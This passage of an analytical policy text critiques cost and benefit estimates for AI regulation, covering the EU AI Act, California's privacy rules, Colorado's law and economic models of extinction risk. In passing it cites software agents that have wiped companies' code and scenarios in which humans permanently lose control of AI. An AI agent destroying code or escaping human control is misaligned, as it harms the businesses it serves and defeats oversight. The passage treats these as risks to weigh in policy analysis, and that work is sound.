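CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had made two mistakes. The main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total, within a range of 5% to 15% given by the Commission. Most firms would also meet some of the requirements in the ordinary course of business, for example by checking that their systems are accurate. The total should therefore be

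cost = €182 billion × share covered × 17% × share of the work not already done

The table applies this formula to the coverage figures that the two sides mentioned. The last column shows, for illustration, the result if firms already did half of what the Act requires.

| Share of AI investment covered | Five-year cost if firms do none of the work already | Five-year cost if they already do half |
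|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6bn | €0.8bn |
| 10% (CEPS) | €3.1bn | €1.6bn |
| 15% | €4.7bn | €2.3bn |
| 35% (Mueller's defence) | €10.9bn | €5.4bn |
| 100% (Mueller's published total) | €31bn | €15.5bn |

Mueller stood by his forecast. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen the 10% figure arbitrarily, and that the sectors on its high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. He added that the definitions were vague and regulators could lengthen the list, so the rules would probably come to cover more of the economy.

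He was partly right about the 10%. CEPS called it an assumption and accepted that other researchers might challenge it. The 10% is also a share of systems, while the 17% applies to investment. If high-risk systems cost twice as much to build as others, that 10% of systems would account for 18% of investment, and the compliance cost would be €5.6 billion rather than €3.1 billion.

But Mueller's defence does not support his total, because coverage of 35% gives €10.9 billion, about a third of the figure he was defending. Even 35% is too high, because the Act lists only particular uses within each sector. In education, for example, CEPS pointed out that it covered only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted. Applying the rate to all AI investment was an error, whatever one thinks of the Act, while the choice between 5% and 15% was a matter of judgment.

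The two sides also disagreed about the baseline, meaning what firms would do without the Act. The Commission said that firms have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway in order to sell them. Mueller answered that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. His point is a good objection to crediting the Act with all the benefits of accurate AI, but it doesn't justify counting work that firms would do anyway as a cost of the Act. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. This position is consistent if most firms are careful and a few careless ones do most of the harm.

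Mueller also wrote that a small business could expect costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought he had added its highest figure for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to its figure of €71,400 for a year's maintenance. The total is a fair estimate of the most that a firm without such a system would spend in its first year. A Commission official called this a "truly exceptional case", because most small firms with high-risk products already had a system to comply with product safety laws. Mueller replied that the cost would then fall on newcomers and protect established firms. Neither side had estimated how many newcomers there would be.

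Both sides paid less attention to timing. Mueller's five-year forecast ran to 2025, although Tech Monitor noted that the Act was unlikely to become law before 2023. The EU adopted it in 2024, and the requirements for high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them further, as part of a package to simplify its digital laws. Any money firms spent on these requirements during the forecast period would therefore have gone to early preparation.

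Mueller's error favored the policy he preferred, and he kept the total after CEPS had explained the mistake. Fisher did the same with his figure of $6 billion a year for Prohibition, but he admitted the fault in his method. Mueller did not, so the evidence that a commitment influenced him is weaker. CEPS had a reason to report low costs, because its client, the Commission, had proposed the law. Yet it also published the 17% and €330,000 figures, which the Act's opponents found most useful.

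### California's official estimate

California's voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020. In 2024 the agency proposed rules requiring businesses to audit their cybersecurity and to assess the risks before using personal data in certain ways. Businesses that used automated systems for significant decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, would also have to tell people and let them opt out. The agency commissioned an economic assessment of the rules from a consultancy, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, whose economists worked with two from a state university.

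Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, began with the hours that a risk assessment would add to a firm's work. After talking to people in the industry, they settled on 120. They priced each hour at $56.40, the average of the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). The cost per firm was therefore

120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768

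The analysts did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law would have to carry out an assessment, so they calculated the cost in three cases.

| Share of businesses covered | Businesses | First-year cost of risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

Their main estimate was $207 million, the average of the three. This is the same as assuming that 58% of businesses are covered, and they gave no evidence for that figure. They assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

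Behnke and colleagues wrote that a complete risk assessment usually occupies several employees for months. They counted only 120 hours because they thought existing laws already required firms to gather most of the information, and they assumed that every firm obeyed those laws. For the same reason, they added nothing for the income a firm would lose if an assessment showed it had to stop using some data. They also counted mainly the cost of the first assessment, although a firm might need several. These choices lower the estimate, but they also raised it by counting the full cost for firms that already did similar work under European or Colorado privacy law.

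The wage is also uncertain because it is a simple average, which implies that office staff, compliance officers and lawyers each do a third of the work. Behnke and colleagues said they had no way to estimate the true shares. If lawyers did half the work and the others a quarter each, the wage would be $67.45 and the cost per firm would be about $8,100, or 20% more. Wages also leave out employers' other costs, such as health insurance and office space.

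For the automated-decision rules, they assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on the changes for 60 working days. They based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about the other parts of the package. At $91.14 an hour, the work would cost each firm $21,874 to $32,810. Averaging the same three cases gave a first-year cost of $835 million.

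### Rinehart's alternatives

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), recalculated these figures over ten years in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (March 2025). His 2026 testimony to a Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, describes AEI as a nonpartisan nonprofit that takes no institutional positions. He thought lawmakers were rushing to regulate AI but allowed that the costs might be justified.

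Rinehart changed several of the official assumptions. He objected to averaging the three cases and preferred to assume that all 52,326 businesses would have to comply. He argued that many small firms would hire outside specialists, and he tried rates of $148 an hour for risk assessments and $395 for programming. He added up ten years of costs, discounting future ones at 2% a year.

Rinehart's totals seem to be about ten times too high. His lowest case keeps the official assumptions for risk assessments. It costs $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to at most $765 million before discounting, but he reported $4 billion to $7 billion. Recalculating from his stated inputs gives a tenth of his published figure in every case.

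| Assumptions | Risk assessments, as published | Risk assessments, recalculated | Automated decisions, as published | Automated decisions, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official average coverage and wages | $4–7bn | $0.5–0.7bn | $18–28bn | $1.8–2.8bn |
| All businesses, official wages | $8–12bn | $0.8–1.2bn | $31–49bn | $3.1–4.8bn |
| All businesses, specialists' rates (highest case) | $32bn | $3.1bn | $210bn | $21bn |

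The official assessment put the cost of the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits, at an average of $1 billion a year over ten years. Rinehart's lowest totals for only two parts of it come to $22 billion. He noticed that his numbers were "eye popping", but concluded that they reflected what California was proposing. The error affects every case equally, which suggests a spreadsheet accident. A prior belief that regulation is very expensive may explain why the result did not prompt him to look for a mistake.

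Even with the slip corrected, Rinehart's preferred estimate is a poor best guess, especially for automated decisions. It assumes that every business is covered, which is a reasonable way to find the highest possible cost. He preferred it, reasoning that all covered businesses will eventually have to comply. But as he explained himself, the rules applied only to businesses that used data in particular ways.

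His point about wages is sound for small firms without their own lawyers or programmers, but consultants' rates don't fit every business, because large firms already employ such people. If a third of firms hired specialists at $148 an hour and the rest used their own staff, the average rate for risk assessments would be about $87, or 54% above the official one.

The chatbot estimates described earlier come from the same article, in which Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer. For the first year of risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, compared with the official 120, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. For automated decisions, ChatGPT's range of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below the official 240 to 360. Rinehart wrote that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs, but this was true only of later years.

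The comparison is also uneven. The official 120 hours are only those that the rule adds to existing duties. By Rinehart's account, he asked the chatbots how many hours a company would need to comply, so their answers may include work it already has to do. He called the estimates "heroic" and a "gut check".

His strongest criticism concerns the later years. Estimates from Claude and Grok were 150 to 240 hours a year after the first, against 18 to 36 in the official assessment. About three-quarters of the ten-year cost he calculated from the models' answers comes from those years. Behnke and colleagues had little evidence for the lower estimate. They took their range, 15% to 30% of the first year's cost, from experience with security audits, then used it again for risk assessments and automated decisions, which involve different work. If each later year cost 60% as much as the first, the ten-year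 cost of risk assessments would be about $1.3 billion before discounting, compared with $765 million at 30%.

In September 2025, Rinehart applied the method to AB 1018, a broader Californian bill that would have regulated most automated systems that help make important decisions. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) reported that most estimates of the cost per firm fell between $2 million and $6 million over ten years, and that the total might reach the trillions. He warned that the totals were sure to be too high because he had matched narrow types of business to broad industries.

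The figures for single firms also look doubtful. The highest was $8.3 million over ten years, but the highest first-year cost Rinehart quoted was $132,000. Even if a firm spent twice that every year, the ten-year total would be only about $2.6 million. The bill's wording did give some reason for large estimates, since California's water board warned that it might cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart's moral commitment is clearer in this article than in his first. He wrote that the bill "effectively criminalizes mathematical efficiency", a moral judgment that no estimate of hours could support.

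Disputes over how many hours compliance takes matter less for frontier AI. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and another trade group called this far too low, and that the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Either figure is tiny for a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one model, so reporting costs of this size cannot settle whether such a rule is worthwhile.

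### When the regulator lowered its own estimate

Business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed the Californian agency to weaken its rules. In May 2025 its board unanimously agreed to do so, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, first published by CalMatters. The revised rules no longer covered advertising based on people's online behaviour, and they counted a system as automated only if it replaced or nearly replaced human judgment. The estimated first-year cost of the automated-decision rules fell from $834 million to $143 million.

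Nearly all of that reduction came from a lower estimate of how many businesses the rules would cover. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency estimated that the narrower rules would apply to 10% of businesses, or 5,233 firms. Multiplying 5,233 by the midpoint of the original cost per firm gives exactly $143 million. A narrower definition does cover fewer firms, but the agency's only stated basis for 10% was its own "knowledge and expertise". A business that expected courts to read the definition broadly could fairly object to that figure, as Mueller had objected to the 10% in Europe. The agency estimated the ten-year cost at $448 million for automated decisions and $621 million for risk assessments.

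The agency's treatment of the cybersecurity audits is harder to defend. Behnke and colleagues assumed that a firm already using a recognised security framework would save 30% of the cost of an audit. After talking to experts, they estimated that 10% of firms with revenue under $100 million, 20% of mid-sized firms and half of the largest used one to assess their security. In its final estimate, the agency applied the 30% saving to every firm, reasoning that the law already required reasonable security, so all businesses "should already be using" a framework.

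This change alone reduces the first-year cost of the audits from $2.05 billion to $1.52 billion. Analysts often assume that firms obey existing law, so the agency could defend the choice if it had applied the same baseline to benefits. Because firms that already have good security would gain less from an audit, the estimated benefit should have fallen. Instead, the agency raised its ten-year estimate of benefits, nearly all from preventing cybercrime, from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though it had also delayed and shortened the audits.

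The agency wrote the rules, so it had a policy preference, and in 2025 it was also under pressure to show that they were cheap. That pressure may explain the new baseline better than any moral commitment to privacy. Supporters of strict rules disliked the outcome, and a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told CalMatters that the rules had become "weaker and weaker".

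Opponents of the rules used the final figures loosely too. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, cited the cost to small businesses in California of nearly $16,000 a year. They described this as a burden for the 29.2 million small businesses in other states, including local coffee shops. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts at most 27,659 small businesses in California that the rules would cover. The rules generally apply to firms that earn over $28 million a year or meet other criteria in the privacy law, so they would cover few coffee shops.

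The rules took effect in January 2026. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those systems, so researchers will soon be able to compare what businesses actually spend with the forecasts, if anybody collects the data.

### Jobs lost to a law that never applied

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, intended mainly to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Crenshaw and Richards report that the Common Sense Institute, a research group in Colorado, expected the state to lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. The Chamber used the institute's method and a commercial model of the economy to estimate the effect of applying the same requirements across the country. The result was a loss of 92,000 jobs if small businesses invested slightly less in AI, and a loss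 of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion if productivity fell by 1%.

Unlike California's estimate, these figures do not come from adding up hours or wages. A model of the whole economy can estimate how many jobs would disappear if productivity fell by 1%, but not whether a law on discrimination would reduce productivity by that much. The estimated loss differs almost eightfold between the Chamber's two versions.

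The state and national forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The Colorado forecast implies $175,000 of lost output per lost job, and the national one about $75,000. Part of the gap may come from different measures, because "output" can mean total sales, which are larger than GDP. Checking this would require the models' inputs.

The Chamber says it supports targeted regulation, and it wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. Its members would also pay to comply. Its policy goal and its financial interest both give it reason to favour a high estimate, but they do not show that the estimate is wrong. The weak part of the estimate is the productivity loss, for which Crenshaw and Richards give no evidence beyond the institute's projection.

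Nobody will be able to check the Colorado forecast, because the 2024 act will never apply (Morrison Foerster 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new law keeps requirements on transparency and consumer rights for automated decisions but, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), drops mandatory risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The state senate's majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

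### The cost of delay

Compliance spending may be the smaller part of what AI regulation costs. The Cato Institute argues in a paper on state and local AI laws that the largest loss is the products and discoveries that never appear because rules discourage people from trying. The paper's libertarian author says its aim is to show why governments should be more restrained.

A rough calculation shows how large this loss could be. Cato cites forecasts that AI will raise the world's output by 2% to 10%. If the gain in Europe is 5% and a rule delays it by one month, the loss would be a twelfth of 5%, or about 0.4% of a year's output. Mueller's figures imply an economy of about €9.7 trillion, so the delay would cost about €40 billion, more than his estimate of total compliance costs.

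The one-month delay is invented, and nobody has evidence that a particular rule would delay AI by a month rather than a day or a year. The same rule might even speed up adoption if it made customers trust AI more, as the Commission argued about its own Act. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding European AI firms back. Because the length of the delay is unknown, an adviser can choose one that suits a prior belief or a moral commitment, and readers can't judge the total without knowing which delay was assumed.

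### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

Most of these estimates are based on the cost of human labor, but AI may soon do much of the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will be able to test other AI systems, write the required reports, watch for safety incidents and notify regulators. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, which makes it harder to attribute their shared conclusion to either side's commitments.

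If O'Keefe and Frazier are right that automation will lower compliance costs, a cost estimate based on today's wages will be too high for a rule that takes effect in a few years. Rinehart asked chatbots how long a company would need to comply, but the company might need less time if it used a chatbot for some of the work. The law professor Paul Ohm goes further and argues that automation will bring compliance costs so close to zero that most rules will impose no burden. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain.

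In the Californian figures, if office staff, compliance officers and lawyers each do 40 of the 120 hours, the lawyers account for $4,024 of the $6,768 cost. Automating all of the other two groups' work would remove two-thirds of the hours but only 41% of the cost. AI can do legal work too, but executives must still decide whether to go ahead with a risky use of data, and in California one of them must attest under penalty of perjury that the firm made its assessment.

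Automation also does little to reduce costs other than paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as reports, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. If an assessment shows that a company must stop using some data, automating the paperwork will not recover the lost income. Regulators might also ask for more reports once each one costs less, so total spending could fall by a smaller percentage than the cost per report.

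Based on their forecast, O'Keefe and Frazier propose that legislators pass a rule now, with a clause that brings it into force only when AI can do the compliance work for less than a set amount. They call this an automatability trigger. It would protect small firms from a rule that takes effect too early, and legislators would not have to guess when the cost will fall.

The trigger, which delays a rule until compliance becomes less expensive, suits rules whose main cost is paperwork. The delay allows harm, which could be large if the systems that create the danger improve faster than the tools that check them. The trigger also depends on an estimate of compliance costs, so an official would have to decide which hours count as new, which firms to include and what an hour is worth. Companies that wanted to postpone the rule would have an incentive to report that compliance was still expensive.

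## Estimates of the benefits and enforcement of AI safety rules

Economists can ask companies how many hours it takes to comply with a safety rule, but they cannot measure the rule's benefits this way because the benefits are harms avoided. If a law requires developers to test their models and no disaster follows, the tests may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger.

As records accumulate, analysts could eventually study small, frequent AI accidents as they study car crashes, by comparing how often they happen with and without a rule. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects such accidents to become a normal part of using AI, and mentions software agents that have wiped companies' code. Jackson and a colleague had earlier used past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters to estimate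 what larger AI accidents might cost, and described cases from millions to billions of dollars or more.

The harms that worry people most have no historical record. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. None has ever happened, so they rely on near misses, trends and, above all, other people's published judgments. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or its future, was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. An assessment that uses 5% therefore relies on a prior belief,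 and a differently worded survey might have produced a different figure.

### What a 1% risk is worth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the value of a statistical life. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, then sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Because the payment protects the rest of a person's life, people could spread it over 10 or 20 years, at 5% to 10% of income a year. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though Jones grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

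The $100,000 is worth paying only if it removes the risk, so Jones adds terms for how well spending works. His equation is equivalent to

risk left = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(s × T)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction without safety spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and s is the share of GDP spent on safety in each of those years, so s × T is total spending in years of GDP. ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, T is ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half.

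Jones then looks for the share of GDP, s, that leaves people best off when spent on reducing the risk, counting only their own lives. His answer is 15.8% a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different parameter values, the best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the rest it was nearly always zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

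These results seem to rest on a mistake in units. In the baseline case, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs $85,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, the reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than later ones, but even they return only about 40 cents of benefit each. On these assumptions the best amount to spend is nothing, yet Jones's equation gives 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

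The discrepancy comes from the length of the period. Jones counts the effect of ten years of spending but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so he compares ten years of results with one year of cost. He gave the same figures in slides from August 2025, and in the abstract of the published chapter he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. His error made safety spending look better, whereas Rinehart's made regulation look worse. Jones called his average of 8% "stunning", and Rinehart called his inflated estimate of the cost of the Californian rules "eye popping". Such surprising results were a good reason to check the arithmetic.

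Correcting the mistake does not change the $100,000, but the result then depends on how much risk the money removes. No evidence supports Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half the removable risk, and it may be far too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars. If spending 1% of one year's GDP, or $850 per person, removed a tenth of the removable risk, each person would gain $5,000. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). He may be correct, but an adviser who agrees needs evidence that particular safety measures work, and the model provides none.

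The calculation also contains moral choices. The $10 million value per life is based on small risks, often around one in 10,000 a year, and applying it to extinction treats the death of everybody at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones also gives no weight to people who are not yet born, except in a variant that adds a future generation as large as the present one. He values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples what is at stake. This change alone raises the recommended spending from zero to about 3% of GDP a year when all ten years of cost are counted.

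### Whose forecast

Some scenarios assume risks much higher than 1%. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an 18-month period in which an AI company's systems progress from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. In the model, the probability of permanently losing human control at full speed is 75% in one case and 25% in another. Gan describes this as a scenario built from risk judgments, not estimates. Many of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed limits on the pace of development.

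The table puts several forecasts into Jones's baseline, assuming the whole risk arrives in ten years. The third column uses his equation, and the fourth counts all ten years of cost.

| Risk with no safety spending | Source of the figure | Yearly spending, Jones's equation | Yearly spending, all costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Jones's baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 5% | Median AI researcher, on one question | 33% | 8% |
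| 10% | The philosopher Toby Ord, for the next century | 40% | 16% |
| 25% | Gan's lower case | 48% | 26% |
| 75% | Gan's higher case | 58% | 37% |

With all costs counted, the recommended spending is zero for any risk below about 2.4%. The forecasters mean somewhat different things by catastrophe, and losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone. The timing of the risk matters as much as its total. Ord's 10% estimate covers a century. Spread evenly, it comes to about 1% a decade, which puts it in the first row. Two advisers could therefore both cite Ord, and one could recommend spending 16% of GDP and the other nothing.

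In Gan's results, the benefit of a single policy depends on the forecast. The policy moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points in one case (from 75% to 51%) and by 11 in the other (from 25% to 14%), although safety work roughly halves the accumulated danger in both.

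Gan avoids putting a price on lives by having the regulator reduce the risk as far as possible within a fixed limit on what customers lose. Somebody still has to set that limit, which is the same moral choice. Gan used Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, to derive the algebra and write the simulations for a study of how AI companies should divide their computing power. Gan disclosed this in the paper and checked the output.

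### Risks worth taking for faster growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what one-time chance of killing everybody would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. Opponents of strict rules may find this question more useful. His August 2025 slides summarise the answers.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extra consumption loses value slowly (γ = 1) | 33% |
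| Extra consumption loses value quickly (γ = 2 or 3) | 2% or less |
| γ = 3, and AI also halves death rates | 25% |

Gamma (γ) plays the same role as η in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Its effect is large because growth can improve a life without limit when γ is 1, but not when it is 2. Valuing 40 remaining years of life at $10 million implies that a year of life today is worth about 4.5 times a year's consumption, or 4.5 units. After 40 years of growth at 10% a year, people consume about 45 times as much. A year of their lives is then worth 8.3 units if γ is 1 but slightly less than 5.5 if γ is 2, and further growth cannot raise the second figure above 5.5. Jones comments that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years in which to enjoy what they already own.

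The acceptable risk rises back to 25% in the third row because that row assumes AI will lengthen lives. Jones reasons that everyone will die of something, and that only the total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or AI. This simplifies the facts and also makes a moral commitment. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths would accept a much smaller risk, even if they agreed with Jones about growth and medicine. The 25% also depends on a prior belief that AI will halve death rates, and there is no more of a track record for that than for extinction.

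The same reasoning applies to the harm from delay. About three million Americans die each year. If AI could halve that number and a safety rule postponed this benefit by a month, about 125,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived longer. This is about 0.04% of the US population, so on a simple count of deaths the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 2,600.

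Counting years of life instead of lives makes the rule easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that the average American has about 44 years left. People who die of ordinary causes are mostly old. If medicine would have given each of them ten more years, the rule needs to lower the risk by only about one in 11,000 to be justified. Agencies normally apply the same value of a statistical life to every death, which favours faster development here. An adviser who thinks that a child's death is a greater loss than a 90-year-old's will be more willing to wait.

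Delay may also fail to improve safety. Gan cites 2026 work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. For example, better technology might end a period in which humanity is vulnerable to engineered diseases. Whether this applies to AI again depends on prior beliefs, because AI could either reduce the danger or be its main source.

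### People alive now and people not yet born

Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. It leaves out future generations, even though they write partly to advise longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future. Many arguments for reducing the risk of extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

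1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
2. The package lowers the probability of such a catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
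4. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package costs less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it saves belong to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion, more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. If the package reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, a statistical life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

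The second step is the weak one. To defend the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the present evidence, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 points. The two calculations use similar values of life and neither counts future generations, so the gap comes from different beliefs about how much safety spending reduces risk. Most of the risk figures in Shulman and Thornley's paper also come from Ord, whom they list among the longtermists. He may be right, but a sceptic would also want estimates from a forecaster with other commitments.

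Most of the $400 billion is for protection against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI, so an adviser also cannot treat the result as an assessment of AI rules. Break-even analysis is more useful here. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety measures would be worth the cost if they lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If a rule also delayed AI by a month, and AI would have raised American output by 5%, the delay would lose about $130 billion, and the rule would need to lower the risk by about one in 5,000. Some readers may believe the first reduction but doubt the second.

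RAND has applied break-even analysis to a similar question. According to its website, a March 2026 study examines whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. An October 2025 report, also according to RAND, examines what must be true for preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth the cost. EPA's warning about missing numbers applies to both questions, because analysts do not know the probability of a disaster, how much of that risk a measure would remove, or how long the measure would delay useful products.

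Shulman and Thornley object to making future generations the main argument for reducing the risk of extinction. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, even a tiny reduction in the risk would justify almost any sacrifice today. A government that believed this might pay researchers to avoid mildly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much, because the most effective measures pass it anyway and each additional measure has less risk left to remove.

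Cost-benefit analysis can count citizens' concern for the future by measuring what they are willing to pay to act on it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild civilisation. This treats a moral commitment as a preference to measure, like a taste for clean beaches. Someone who believes that future people have rights would object that the $5 shows how little voters care about those people, but not what voters owe them.

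### Evasion, relocation and copying

All these benefits depend on the rule working. If Shulman and Thornley's package achieved only half the reduction they assume, its benefit would fall to $323 billion and the package would fail their cautious test. The result also depends on who escapes the rule, as it does with the dosing rule.

Relocation reduces the benefits of a rule against catastrophe more than it does for most rules. If a factory moves abroad to avoid a limit on fumes, people near the old site still breathe cleaner air. If an AI developer moves, a disaster caused by its model could still reach the country it left, which has also lost the company. Gan accounts for foreign and domestic competitors by limiting the delay to any AI capability, to 12 months in the main scenario, because a rival could overtake the regulated company during a longer delay. An analyst who leaves rivals out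 will overstate the benefits of a slowdown, which favors its supporters. Assuming that a rival will immediately fill every gap leads to the conclusion that no national rule has any benefit, which favors opponents of regulation.

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. A government cannot recall these models, and a rule that binds only the original developer does not restrain later users. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that controls weaken over time even without such publication, because hardware gets cheaper, methods improve and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's model, people and organisations compare the value of a dangerous capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth having, so the regulator has more to watch. Export controls and rules on cloud computing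 raise the cost and so delay the spread.

A cost-benefit analysis that assumes the same benefit every year will miss the decline in a rule's benefits as AI capabilities are copied. Suppose a rule costs $5 billion a year and prevents $10 billion of expected harm in its first year. If the benefit stayed constant, the rule would cost $50 billion over ten years and prevent $100 billion of harm. If copying halves the benefit each year, the ten-year total is only about $20 billion, and after the second year the rule costs more than it prevents. The right advice might be to adopt a temporary rule and use the time to build other defences. Sytsma suggests controlling the things that turn an AI capability into a harm, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, these might be laboratory materials.

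Enforcement also depends on what inspectors can see. Gan cites research showing that computing power can be detected and measured, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. A rule about large training runs is therefore fairly easy to check. It is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some research does both. A rule requiring companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety would give them a reason to relabel existing work as safety research, so an analyst should not assume full compliance.

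The regulator also needs staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main office for understanding advanced AI, has an operating budget of $15 million. IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the readiness tasks in the Trump administration's AI plan. A regulator with the power to block models would probably need more. The extra money is trivial compared with the other costs in these calculations, but the rules may never produce their benefits without it. An analyst who counts the benefits of a well-staffed regulator should also count its budget.

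A weak AI safety rule could be worse than none. According to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, researchers modelled a developer and a company that adapts its AI for particular uses. Each can save money by leaving safety to the other, and the best outcome comes when regulators require both to invest enough in it. The companies in the model care only about revenue and costs, so the model probably exaggerates the danger for firms that worry about their reputation. The result is still a reason not to assume that a weak rule brings a proportionate share of a strong rule's benefits.

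For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers questioned 24 American specialists in three rounds in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The specialists expressed limited optimism about whether most were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. Their answers combine feasibility and desirability, which an assessment should separate because a measure can be desirable but infeasible.

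### Three bills in Congress

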